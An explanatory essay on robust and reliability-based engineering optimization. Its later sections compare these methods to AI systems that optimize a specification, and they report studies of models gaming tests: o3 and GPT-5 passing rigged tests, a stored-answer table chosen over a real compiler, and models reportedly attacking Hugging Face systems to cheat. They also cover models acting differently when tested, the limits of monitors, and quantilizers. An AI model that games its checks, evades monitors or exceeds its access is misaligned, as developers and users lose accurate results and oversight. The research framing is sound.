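The designer chooses Ω. With Ω = 3, the floor needs a reserve of 3 × √100 × 10, or 300 kilograms, compared with 1,000 kilograms for the box. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that if the errors are independent and symmetric, the probability of violating the constraint is at most exp(−Ω²/2). This is about 1.1 percent for Ω = 3 and 1.5 in 100 million for Ω = 6. The saving grows with the number of uncertain quantities. For 400 machines, the reserve is 4,000 kilograms with the box and 600 kilograms with the ellipsoid at Ω = 3.

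The ellipsoid also contains cases the designer has already ruled out, such as a single machine that is 30 kilograms too heavy. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore recommend using only the part of the ellipsoid inside the box, which gives the same probability guarantee.

Their investment example shows how much the choice of uncertainty set can affect the solution. An investor can divide money among 300 assets. The safest is a bank account that returns 4 percent. The most promising has a nominal return of 100 percent, but its actual return can be 115 percentage points higher or lower. With a box-shaped set, the robust solution puts everything in the bank, since no other asset has a guaranteed return as high. With an ellipsoidal set, it spreads the money over many assets. In 10,000 simulations with independent returns, this portfolio earned 70 percent on average and never less than 57 percent.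 Putting everything into the most promising asset earned 99 percent on average but lost 15 percent in the worst simulation.

The operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a simpler way to control the performance that a designer gives up for protection, which they called the "price of robustness". The designer chooses a number Γ, and the constraint must hold when any Γ of the uncertain coefficients take their worst values and the others stay nominal. Setting Γ to zero gives the ordinary problem, and setting it to the number of uncertain coefficients gives the box, where all of them can take their worst values at once. For the floor with 100 machines, Γ = 30 requires a reserve of 300 kilograms, the same as the ellipsoid with Ω = 3. With n uncertain coefficients, the probability of a violation is at most exp(−Γ²/2n), which is again 1.1 percent for the floor. A linear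 program remains linear under this method, so it also suits very large problems and decisions that must be whole numbers.

These probability guarantees depend on the errors being independent. If one manufacturer made all the machines and understated every weight by 5 percent of the nominal value, the floor would have to carry 10,500 kilograms, 200 more than its limit. If all 300 returns took their lowest values together, the investor's diversified portfolio would lose about 9 percent instead of earning at least 57 percent. The box protects against both cases, which is why its solutions are more conservative.

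### Choosing the rod by its probability of failure

Reliability-based optimization starts from a probability distribution. Suppose the load on the steel rod from earlier sections averages 100 kilonewtons (kN) with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and its yield strength averages 250 MPa with a standard deviation of 5 percent. Both are normally distributed and independent. A rod with a cross-section of A square millimeters yields at an average force of 0.25A kilonewtons, so its reliability index is

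β = (0.25A − 100) / √((0.0125A)² + 10²)

The numerator is the average margin in kilonewtons, and the denominator is its standard deviation. A safety factor of 1.5 against yielding requires an area of 600 square millimeters. The average margin is then 50 kN and its standard deviation is 12.5 kN, so the index is 4.0. A target index of 3 requires only 545 square millimeters. The last column of the table gives the probability of yielding if the true standard deviation of the load is 15 percent.

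| Cross-section | Reason for the choice | Reliability index | Probability of yielding | Probability with 15% load scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² | No margin | 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 545 mm² | Target index of 3 | 3.0 | 1.3 in 1,000 | 14 in 1,000 |
| 600 mm² | Safety factor of 1.5 | 4.0 | 3 in 100,000 | 1.4 in 1,000 |

For most structures, the margin depends on many uncertain quantities in a complicated way, and no simple formula gives the reliability index. Engineers often use the first-order reliability method in these cases. They transform each uncertain quantity into a normally distributed variable with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This places the average condition at the origin, and the conditions that just cause failure form a surface. The point on that surface closest to the origin is the most probable point of failure, and its distance from the origin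 is the reliability index, β. The method estimates the failure probability as Φ(−β).

For the 545-square-millimeter rod, the most probable point is a load of about 125 kN combined with a strength of about 229 MPa. The rod is therefore most likely to yield when the load is 25 percent above average and the steel 8 percent weaker than average. About two-thirds of the variance in the margin comes from the load, so an engineer who wants a thinner rod should first try to control or measure the load.

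The estimate is exact for the rod because its failure surface is a straight line. When the surface is curved, the method replaces it with a flat one that touches it at the most probable point. If there are two uncertain quantities and failure occurs at a distance of 3 in every direction, the surface is a circle. The method still gives 1.3 in 1,000, but the true probability is 11 in 1,000. Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, in *Robust Design Optimization via Failure Domain Bounding*, warn that one cannot know whether a first-order estimate is too high or too low. They propose calculating an upper bound instead, which is safe but may be much higher than the true probability.

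### A search inside a search

The most direct alternative is to sample random conditions and count how often the design fails. In *A New Study on Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, Tu, Choi and Park cite a rule that the number of samples should be at least ten divided by the failure probability. For each design the optimizer considers, a reliability index of 3 therefore requires about 7,500 samples, and an index of 4 requires more than 300,000.

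The first-order method needs far fewer calculations, but it puts one optimization inside another. The outer search changes the design, and for every new design an inner search finds the most probable point for each constraint. With 20 outer steps, five constraints and ten simulations per inner search, the total is 1,000 simulations. If each took three hours, like those of Yeh's power modules, they would take 125 days on one computer.

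Tu and colleagues reduced the work by reversing the inner search. Their performance measure approach fixes the distance at the target index and searches for the worst performance there, whereas the usual approach finds the distance to failure and compares it with the target. If the worst performance is acceptable, the design meets the target. For the 600-square-millimeter rod and a target of 3, the lowest margin at that distance is 50 − 3 × 12.5, or 12.5 kN, so the rod is stronger than necessary. For the 545-square-millimeter rod, the lowest margin is about zero.

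Unlike the usual inner search, this one always has an answer. In their test problem, Tu and colleagues minimized the sum of the averages of two quantities, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to take any value within 1 of its average. The constraints were x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 10 and 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 10, and the probabilities of violating them could be at most 2 and 3 percent, respectively. From one starting point, the usual approach moved to a design that could not fail, so there was no failure point to find. The index became infinite, and the search broke down.

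From another starting point, the usual approach needed ten inner searches, compared with two for the performance measure approach. Both gave a minimum of 8.353. The difference was large partly because both constraints were linear. Tu and colleagues expect their approach to need fewer steps in general, but recommend the usual one for constraints that the current design violates.

This test problem is simple enough to check exactly. At the reported optimum, the true probabilities of violating the constraints are about 1.1 and 1.7 percent, well below the permitted 2 and 3 percent. The first-order estimate was too high and put them at the permitted limits. With exact probabilities, the minimum would have been about 8.25, and without any uncertainty it would be 6.67. Most of the reported optimum's increase over 6.67 therefore comes from the reliability requirement, and a small part comes from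 the approximation.

### A bridge with and without a reliability requirement

*Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* (Dapogny, Prando and Thibert, 2025) contains one of the few published comparisons of the material used in deterministic and reliability-based versions of the same structure. The structure is a flat model of a bridge that stands on its lower edge and carries a downward load along the top. The deterministic optimum used 0.245 units of material and had a compliance of 40.4.

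They then let the load vary in both directions and minimized the material while limiting the probability that the compliance would exceed 40. The deterministic bridge slightly exceeds this limit even under the intended load, so under the varying load it would probably exceed it more than half the time.

Dapogny and colleagues made the problem easier to solve by replacing the probability limit with a stricter condition based on conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. For a required reliability of 90 percent, the average compliance in the worst 10 percent of cases must not exceed 40, which ensures that at most 10 percent of cases are above 40. The table gives the amount of material in the resulting bridges for two values of the load's standard deviation, measured relative to the intended load.

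| Required probability of meeting the limit | Material with 5.6% scatter | Material with 10% scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 99% | 0.84 | 0.64 |

Requiring only a 1 percent probability of meeting the limit still raised the material by 49 percent with the smaller scatter and 79 percent with the larger. At that probability, the stricter condition substituted for the original one limits the average over the worst 99 percent of cases, which is almost the ordinary average. The optimizer therefore had to make the bridge stiff against sideways loads, although the original condition would have allowed 99 percent of cases to fail. Much of the extra material was needed only because of the substitution.

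The last two rows also contain designs that are not optimal. A bridge that meets the condition with 10 percent scatter should also meet it with 5.6 percent, so 0.84 cannot be the least material for the smaller scatter. Dapogny and colleagues estimated each average from only ten sampled loads, so the worst 1 percent is less than one sample. They give the probability limits but not the failure probabilities of the finished bridges. The comparison suggests that 99 percent reliability in this problem needs no more than about 2.6 times the material of the deterministic design, but it does not establish the true minimum.

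### The new optimum has its own edge

As with a safety factor, the optimizer usually leaves no margin beyond the new requirement. In the drug company's robust plan, the agent runs out exactly when its content is 0.5 percent low. In the problem from Tu and colleagues, the optimized design sat exactly on both probability limits. An error in describing the uncertainty therefore directly weakens the design.

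The rod was sized for an index of 3 on the assumption that the load scatter is 10 percent. If the scatter is actually 15 percent, the rod yields ten times as often as intended. An engineer who estimates that 15 percent scatter from ten measured loads will get 10 percent or less about one time in eleven. Designing for an index of 3 with 15 percent scatter requires about 601 square millimeters, almost the same area as a safety factor of 1.5 gives. The extra area from the safety factor, which looks wasteful at 10 percent scatter, therefore also protects against underestimating the scatter.

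An optimizer that can choose among sources of uncertainty also tends to select the ones the engineer has underestimated. Suppose 20 suppliers sell equally variable steel, and each provides ten test results. The optimizer will choose the supplier with the lowest measured scatter, because its steel appears to allow the thinnest rod. That measured scatter will typically be about 40 percent below the true value. The surrogate models in earlier experiments led to the same kind of bias, but their errors were in the predicted performance.

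Bae, Kim and Jang (2018), in *Reliability-based design optimization under sampling uncertainty*, propose a way to allow for errors in the calculated failure probability. In one example, the true failure probability is 1 percent and the target is 1.3 percent. With 1,000 samples, the upper end of the estimate at 95 percent confidence is 1.52 percent, so the design does not pass. The engineer can either move the design slightly away from failure, which makes the product heavier or more expensive, or increase the number of samples to 2,970, which makes development more expensive. More samples reduce only the random error of counting failures, not the error from assuming the wrong load scatter, which affects every sample.

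In robust optimization, the engineer must choose the shape and size of the uncertainty set. Crespo, Giesy and Kenny (2006), in *Strict Constraint Feasibility in Analysis and Design of Uncertain Systems*, acknowledge that an expert's choice "may be fairly arbitrary." They suggest measuring how far a set can expand around the nominal conditions before it reaches conditions under which the design fails. If a constraint is active under nominal conditions, this distance is zero.

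In Crespo and colleagues' later problem, which had two design variables and two uncertain quantities, the measured robustness depended strongly on whether the expanding set was a circle or a rectangle. With a circle, the most robust design tolerated changes of up to 53 percent. One design close to a constraint boundary was much more robust than another farther away. Moving a design away from its limits does not always make it more robust, because the distance to the boundary measures how much the designer could change the dimensions, which may differ from how much the uncertain conditions can change.

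The optimization used a rectangle to represent the possible variations in two quantities, with one side four times as long as the other. Once the rectangle allowed variations of more than 26 percent in one quantity and 104 percent in the other, no design could satisfy the constraints at every point in it. The designer would then have to learn more about the conditions, relax a requirement or accept some risk of failure.

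### Highly optimized tolerance

Carlson and Doyle (1998), in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, argued that protecting a system against expected disturbances tends to make it fragile in other ways. In their theory, design and evolution can produce systems that perform well and withstand the uncertainties in the design problem, but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. These systems have specialized structures that would be very unlikely to arise at random.

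One of their models is a forest on a grid. A spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. The designer leaves some cells empty as firebreaks, placing them to save as many trees as possible on average, given where sparks usually fall.

A simpler version shows how the fragility arises. Suppose a planner can divide a forest into 20 plots, and a fire burns the whole plot in which it starts. A road runs through one half of the forest, where 99 percent of the sparks fall. Within each half, the sparks are spread evenly and the plots are equal in size. If the planner puts n plots near the road and 20 − n in the remote half, the average fraction of the forest that burns in a fire is

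0.99 × 0.5/n + 0.01 × 0.5/(20 − n)

The best division has 18 small plots near the road and two large remote ones. Suppose a new campsite reverses the pattern, so that 99 percent of the sparks fall in the remote half.

| Plots near the road and in the remote half | Average loss with expected sparks | Average loss with reversed sparks | Largest possible fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5% |
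| 18 and 2 | 3.0% | 24.8% | 25% |
| 15 and 5 | 3.4% | 9.9% | 10% |

The optimum loses two-fifths less of the forest than equal plots do under the expected pattern, but about five times as much under the reversed one. Even under the expected pattern, it has many small fires and occasional very large ones. Carlson and Doyle argued that this could explain power laws, in which the frequency of an event is proportional to its size raised to a fixed power. In *The power of design*, Newman (2000) notes that power laws appear in physics, economics and linguistics, and presents the theory as a possible explanation for many of them.

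Michelle Girvan, J. Doyne Farmer and Newman later showed that optimization does not have to produce very large events. They added risk aversion to the forest model by giving extra weight to large losses, which made disastrous fires much less likely. The last row of the table shows a similar effect. Limiting every plot to a tenth of the forest raises the average loss from 3.0 to 3.4 percent but reduces the largest possible fire from 25 to 10 percent. The original design allowed large fires because it minimized only the average loss.

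The theory also has limited support as a general law. Random growth can also produce power laws, so finding one in a system does not show that anyone optimized it. The forest planner has a fixed number of plots, so an extra plot near the road always leaves one fewer elsewhere. Other designs have no such strict tradeoff: Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's six-node truss became stable against small loads in every direction with three thin extra bars. Protection against expected disturbances can therefore bring new fragility, but how much depends on whether it competes for resources with protection against unexpected ones.

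### Protecting against errors in the probabilities

The forest planner relied on a single probability distribution. Distributionally robust optimization instead considers a set of distributions close to the estimated one and minimizes the average cost under the worst of them. If P is the estimated distribution, the problem is to choose a design that minimizes

max E_Q[cost], over all distributions Q near P

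where E_Q is the average under distribution Q. Dapogny and colleagues used this method for topology optimization in response to the objection that engineers rarely know the true distribution.

In most of their examples, they measured the distance between two distributions by moving probability to turn one into the other. Each amount of probability moved is multiplied by the square of the distance it moves, and the measure is the smallest possible total. A limit of 0.1 allows a tenth of the probability to move by one unit, or all of it by about 0.32 units. The designer chooses this limit, called the radius, and the optimizer selects a design for the most harmful shift within it.

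Dapogny and colleagues' clearest test used a mast with two arms that carry cables. The estimated load distribution assigned a probability of one half to the weight of the cables alone, and one quarter each to the same weight with wind from the left and with wind from the right. The ordinary design minimized the average compliance over these cases. They then optimized three robust masts with the same amount of material and applied 14 other loads to all four designs. Some of these loads pulled the arms sideways, and ten had randomly chosen directions. The averages in the table are calculated from the compliances they published.

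| Mast | Average compliance under estimated distribution | Average under 14 other loads | Highest under 14 other loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.71 | 48.0 | 196 |
| Robust, radius 0 | 3.09 (14% higher) | 9.7 | 28 |
| Robust, radius 5 | 3.37 (24% higher) | 7.6 | 20 |
| Robust, radius 10 | 3.44 (27% higher) | 7.4 | 19 |

The robust mast with a radius of zero differs from the ordinary one because the method also blurs each estimated load slightly, which makes the problem easier to compute. Most of the benefit came from this small added uncertainty, and increasing the radius from 5 to 10 changed little. The mast with a radius of 10 was stiffer than the ordinary one under 12 of the 14 other loads. It was less stiff under the remaining two, which both combined the usual cable weight with opposing sideways forces lower down.

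A similar penalty appeared in an L-shaped beam designed for a horizontal load. Allowing for a known distribution of loads raised the compliance under the intended load by 10 percent, and allowing for errors in that distribution raised it by 17 to 24 percent. But the resulting beam had a rounded inner corner, which reduces stress concentration under vertical loads, and it was stiffer than the ordinary designs when the load differed from the intended one.

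The method takes much more computing time. Optimizing the ordinary mast took about half an hour on a laptop, and optimizing each robust mast took about ten hours. Each evaluation of a robust mast used 30 load cases, compared with three for the ordinary one.

These results partly answer Carlson and Doyle's concern, because the robust masts resisted many loads that were not in the estimated distribution. However, all 14 test loads acted at the same four places as the original loads, where the optimizer had prepared for forces in other directions. The tests did not include forces anywhere else, buckling or a defective joint. Choosing a radius can also give the designer less control than expected. For a horizontally loaded beam, increasing the radius from 1 to 5 hardly changed the design, because the assumed blur around the single known load, not the radius, now limited which loads the optimizer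 considered.

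## What the engineering experience shows about AI systems that optimize a specification

Robust optimization depends on an engineer who can describe the conditions a structure may meet, but developers of AI systems often cannot list everything they want from the result. The argument that a strong optimizer will then settle on a bizarre solution predates today's language models, and researchers can now check parts of it against measurements from 2025 and 2026.

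### Edge instantiation

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2016) proposed in *Edge instantiation* that for most goals people might write down or teach to an advanced AI, the highest-scoring outcome lies at an extreme. The people who set the goal would see that outcome as a very unnatural version of what they asked for, or as something else altogether.

Bill Hibbard suggested giving AI systems the goal of making people smile, learned from pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently powerful system would fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. Such a goal rewards the number of faces, whatever their size. With a fixed amount of material, halving the width of every face makes room for eight times as many, so the faces keep shrinking, as the steel rod did until it reached its stress limit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed more generally that maximizing some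 aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values.

Yudkowsky also expects simple patches to fail, because each patch removes one extreme solution and the new maximum is another extreme. Suppose an AI's owner tells it to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workshop because more water earns a higher score. If the owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other machines to move the rest. If the owner caps the score at four buckets, the AI can still raise the probability of reaching four buckets from 99.9 to 99.99 percent by repeatedly filling the cauldron.

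The argument is a hypothesis about advanced systems. It assumes that a goal leaves out people's other values unless someone adds them, and that those values are too complex to write out in full. Yudkowsky expects weaker systems to have much less trouble because they have fewer strategies to choose from. He warns that their good behavior could mislead developers. Similarly, Drela's airfoils became worse in practice as the optimizer gained more variables.

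Structural optimization shows the same mechanism on a small scale. The six-node truss had no resistance to some side loads because nobody had specified any. Drela's airfoil gained a new bump for each flight condition he added, much as the 50-kilogram rule led to a new way of flooding the workshop. But a patch that covered a whole class of small loads did repair the truss, so the engineering evidence counts mainly against patches that deal with one case at a time.

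The engineering experience gives little support to the claim about most goals. The best insulation thickness for the hot tank was in the middle of the range, and most of the constraints that Tian and colleagues counted were not active. An active constraint does not make a design bizarre, either. A rod stressed exactly to its limit is still recognizable as a rod. Finally, the cauldron example needs a system that can invent actions its owner never considered. No structural optimizer can do that. A program that sizes bars, for example, can only change their sizes.

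### How often AI models exploit a test

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when an AI model earns a high score through actions that its developers or users did not intend. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was one of the first detailed reports on it. OpenAI's model o3 gamed 0.7 percent of its runs on a broad set of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, it gamed about 30 percent of its runs, including every run of one task. The research tasks were harder, and the model could also read the whole scoring program, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

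o3 did not simply misunderstand the task. When METR asked it whether one of its gaming plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Human testers earned money for high scores on the same tasks, yet METR's staff knew of only one who had gamed a task in a similar way. However, the testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

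Deciding what counts as gaming often takes judgment. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided much of this difficulty by making honest success impossible. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. The instructions might imply, for example, that a function should return 2 while the test required 3. They told the models to follow the instructions, so any model that passed the changed tests had violated them, and an ideal model would score zero.

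OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of tasks in large software projects when one expected answer was wrong, and 54 percent when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9 percent of short programming problems when one expected answer was wrong. The model could pass these tasks only by gaming the tests, so the rates do not show how often it would game an ordinary task.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks that had an honest solution, such as cleaning data or using a computer log to find the cause of a fault. The share of runs in which a model gamed the task ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman then made the honest work harder while leaving the same shortcuts available. The median length of successful honest solutions rose from 12 steps to 23, and all 13 models gamed the tasks more often. The rate for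 o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from zero to 1.8 percent, a change too small to be statistically reliable by itself.

The behavior also occurs outside programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) used eight settings, five of which did not involve writing code. In one, a model acting as a sales assistant could reach its quarterly quota only by recording a sale that did not count. Every leading model in the study gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings.

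They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 percent, depending on the pair. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest the difference may be because much of the training used coding tasks. They could not tell how much of the increase came from shortcuts the models learned in training and how much from the style of reasoning that such training produces.

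### A compiler that was only a table

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to structural optimization because a separate search program chose among the designs. AI models wrote 30 large programs, including databases and operating systems. The models could see tests that checked each feature separately. A hidden set of tests combined the same features, as a real user would, without adding requirements beyond the specification. The difference between the scores on the two sets measures how much the visible score overstates the program's quality.

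One task was to write a compiler, which translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. A model wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Another attempt was a long table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97 percent of them and none of the hidden ones. The search program kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

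Such deliberate shortcuts were rare. More often, the parts of a program worked separately but not together. For example, one database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but some of it is probably ordinary failure at a difficult task. The gap tended to be larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

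Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models game their specifications less. Zhao and colleagues found smaller differences between visible and hidden scores in more capable models, while Zhong and colleagues generally found more cheating in them, except among Claude models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews newer cases, some of them much more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Because the review collects striking incidents, it does not show how often such cases occur.

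### What changed the rates

Small changes in the instructions or the test environment sometimes had large effects.

| Change | Models and tasks | Gaming before | Gaming after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions to stop and report faulty tests | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Strict instructions | GPT-5, large projects | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
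| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5, large projects | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Better-protected test environment | Average of 13 models | 6.5% | 0.8% | Thaman |

Instructions did not reliably prevent cheating. The strict wording that almost stopped GPT-5 from cheating on short problems left o3's cheating rate at 33 percent. In METR's experiment, o3 planned to game one research task in 80 percent of runs. According to the table Rogero reproduces, the rate was still 80 percent when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and it was 95 percent when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended. Each wording was tested in only 20 runs, so the increase is three runs and may be chance.

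Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicit bans on a particular shortcut worked better in some settings and brought gaming close to zero in the sales task. But they point out that a developer would rarely know every possible shortcut in advance. A ban covers only the shortcut it specifies, much as an extra flight condition in Drela's airfoil problem covers only that condition.

A developer can change the environment without predicting the shortcut so exactly. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the models then solved fewer ordinary tasks because they had lost useful information. Thaman restricted which files a model could read and change, and checked more of the intermediate steps. Gaming fell by 88 percent, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.

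Adding tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues let the models see tests that combined features, the difference between scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, as the model had difficulty satisfying a larger set of tests that required conflicting changes to closely connected code.

METR warns that punishing a model during training whenever a monitor catches it gaming the scoring program rewards gaming that the monitor cannot detect. It recommends repairing the scoring program instead. This is much like an engineer adding a missing requirement to an optimization problem.

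### The case that no ill intent is needed

Structural optimization can support three different views of AI. The most worrying is that strong search removes whatever the specification leaves out. The program that designed the six-node truss compared numbers and kept the design with the lowest compliance, without any intent to deceive. Any process that keeps higher-scoring behavior can do the same, so good intentions in the system would not prevent the problem, and a stronger search would make it worse. The stored table of answers is almost a pure example, because the search program that chose it could not distinguish a compiler from a table.

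This view correctly implies that extra margin is often the wrong remedy. Raising the pass mark from 53 to 97 percent would have rejected the genuine compiler and accepted the table. Most of the measured AI failures come from missing requirements or faulty measures, so they resemble the truss and the checkerboard patterns more than the steel rod.

The unstated requirements most at risk are those that take the most material or work to meet, not everything the specification leaves out. A topology optimizer removes a brace because the brace uses material that could do more good elsewhere. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, which gives it many habits that nobody specified, and further training pushes against a habit only if the habit lowers the score. The results from Thaman fit this account, because gaming became more common when honest work took more steps.

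Training also differs from a single structural calculation because it consists of a vast number of trials, which give the optimizer many chances to find a flaw in the score but also let developers notice it. A search can exploit a flaw without any intent, but this does not show that AI models lack intent. When o3 answers that its plan goes against the user's wishes, it has information about the purpose of the task that no truss program has, so the engineering cases cannot show what a system will do with such information.

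### The case that the problem is manageable

The same engineering record can support optimism. Three thin bars stabilized the six-node truss, and airliners became very safe through several imperfect measures used together. AI developers can likewise disturb the test conditions, hide some of the tests and protect the scoring program. In Thaman's experiment, gaming fell by 88 percent with almost no loss of performance, which is about as favorable as the result for the truss.

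The weak point is the set of disturbances. The truss had eight possible motions, so small loads in eight independent directions were enough to test all of them. A program with 20 features has 190 pairs of features, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million combinations in all, and a developer who sees one combination work learns little about the others. There are even more things that people might want from an AI system but not mention, and nobody has a list of independent directions that covers them. This may be why tests of feature combinations helped with the database but not with the compiler.

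To add a missing requirement, a developer must first identify it or a class that contains it. Giving GPT-5 the option to ask a human for help worked well partly because it covered a class of problems, namely any task the model recognized as faulty. The same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

AI developers can run a model thousands of times at little expense, whereas an aircraft manufacturer may have only one airframe to break. Copies of a model are also identical, so testing one can reveal a flaw that they all share. But even many successful trials leave considerable uncertainty. If a model behaves well in 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Supporting a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, which Acar and colleagues calculated for aircraft structures, would take about 30 million tests without a failure.

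Those tests would also have to resemble actual use. Aircraft designers learned about fatigue from the Comet accidents and changed their designs, and AI developers can likewise learn from a model that writes a bad program. Developers could not learn this way if the first serious failure were irreversible, which is the situation that most concerns Yudkowsky. They would have to rely instead on the record of earlier, weaker systems, which may never have had the dangerous option.

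This view also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. That is safe to assume for a truss, but developers have to check it for a language model, and testing may not be enough to establish it.

### The case that structures are a poor guide

A skeptic can object that structural engineers have three advantages that AI developers lack. They know the physics well enough to calculate what a new beam will do. They can load it until it breaks. And wind loads are not chosen to exploit the beam's weakest point, nor does the beam perform differently when it is being inspected.

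Unlike a load on a bridge, an AI model can take its evaluation into account. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models wrote, in extremely rare cases, that they might be in a test. But a model may suspect a test without saying so, and the developers of most of these models do not show the models' full reasoning. The same paper cites an Anthropic experiment in which making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to remark that it was being tested also made it, in some cases, more likely to misbehave. Rogero describes models that looked for other ways to get answers after developers had blocked one source.

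But engineers often knew much less than this objection suggests, as the early tests of thin cylinders showed. Loads can also respond to a design. The wind forces that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, for example, depended on how the deck was moving. Even a passive structure can give a misleading test result, as the Comet fuselage did.

Robust optimization treats the load as an opponent who sees the finished design and picks the worst case, so its mathematics does not require a passive environment. But the opponent's possible moves must be specified, and nobody can list all the moves open to a model that can write its own programs. Missing variables are therefore a more basic difficulty than active opposition, although opposition makes every missing variable more dangerous.

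AI developers have some advantages over structural engineers. They can ask a model to explain its plan, and they can tell it the purpose of a task. In one case, more careful wording of the instructions reduced a model's cheating rate from 92 to 1 percent. Automated monitors that read the models' work caught 86 to 89 percent of cheating on the short problems that Zhong and colleagues used, but only 42 to 65 percent in large, more complex projects, where developers would need them most.

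The comparison with structures is therefore more useful for understanding how the problem arises than for estimating the risk. It explains why a search guided only by a score will exploit errors in that score. It provides no failure rate for AI and no reason to expect that a remedy will be as simple as adding three thin bars.

### Quantilizers

An engineer who wants a margin moves the design away from a known limit. When the danger is an unknown flaw in the score, there is no limit to measure from, but a developer can still restrict how far the system moves from familiar behavior. Jessica Taylor proposed a precise way to do this, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked.)

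A quantilizer begins with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by their expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If the base distribution gives an action a the probability γ(a), the quantilizer chooses it with a probability p(a) of at most γ(a)/q. For any hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

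Σ p(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a)

A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of actions causes, on average, at most 1/q times as much hidden harm as the base distribution. If it picks from the top 10 percent, the average harm is at most ten times as high. This limit holds wherever the hidden harm lies, so the developer does not have to know what is missing from the score. MIRI adds that no other strategy with the same limit on harm can achieve a higher expected score.

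Suppose people are equally likely to propose any of 1,000 business plans, and one has a hidden flaw that would cost $1 million. A randomly chosen plan then has an average hidden loss of $1,000. Suppose also that the plans' predicted profits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $20,000. In the worst case, the flawed plan has the highest predicted profit.

| How the system chooses | Average gain in predicted profit | Average hidden loss in the worst case | Net result |
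|---|---|---|---|
| Random plan | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Random plan from the top 10% | about $35,000 | $10,000 | about +$25,000 |
| Random plan from the top 1% | about $53,000 | $100,000 | about −$47,000 |
| Best plan | about $65,000 | $1,000,000 | about −$935,000 |

Going from the top 10 percent of plans to the top 1 percent raises the predicted profit by about half but multiplies the possible hidden loss by ten. Moderate optimization therefore gives the best guaranteed result in this example. If the highest-scoring plans had no hidden flaws, the quantilizer would give up some profit for no benefit.

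Many developers already do something similar when they generate several answers with a language model and keep the one with the highest score. With n answers, any particular answer is at most n times as likely to be selected as it was to appear in a single attempt. Suppose a model games a task in 0.7 percent of attempts, as o3 did on METR's software tasks, and gaming always earns the top score. Keeping the best of 10 attempts raises the rate to 6.8 percent, and keeping the best of 100 raises it to about 50 percent. The limit therefore gives little protection when the model already produces bad answers some of the time and the developer selects from many attempts.

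MIRI acknowledges that the method depends heavily on the base distribution and works poorly for repeated decisions. If the harms from separate decisions add up, the factor of ten still holds. But if a particular combination of choices causes the harm, quantilizing each choice separately can make that combination 100 times as likely for two decisions and a million times as likely for six. The method also does poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results, because the expected hidden harm is then already high under the base distribution. A wiki entry, *Quantilization* (2024), describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

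A quantilizer relies on the record of ordinary actions because the limit is unknown. The base distribution takes the place of measured scatter, and the past results of those actions take the place of a destructive test. Bridge designers before Tacoma Narrows relied on a similar record, but after a series of modest changes, their designs were very different from the bridges that had supplied the original evidence. A quantilizer would have the same weakness if developers kept adding its own actions to the base distribution.

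### Penalties for uncertainty and limits on search

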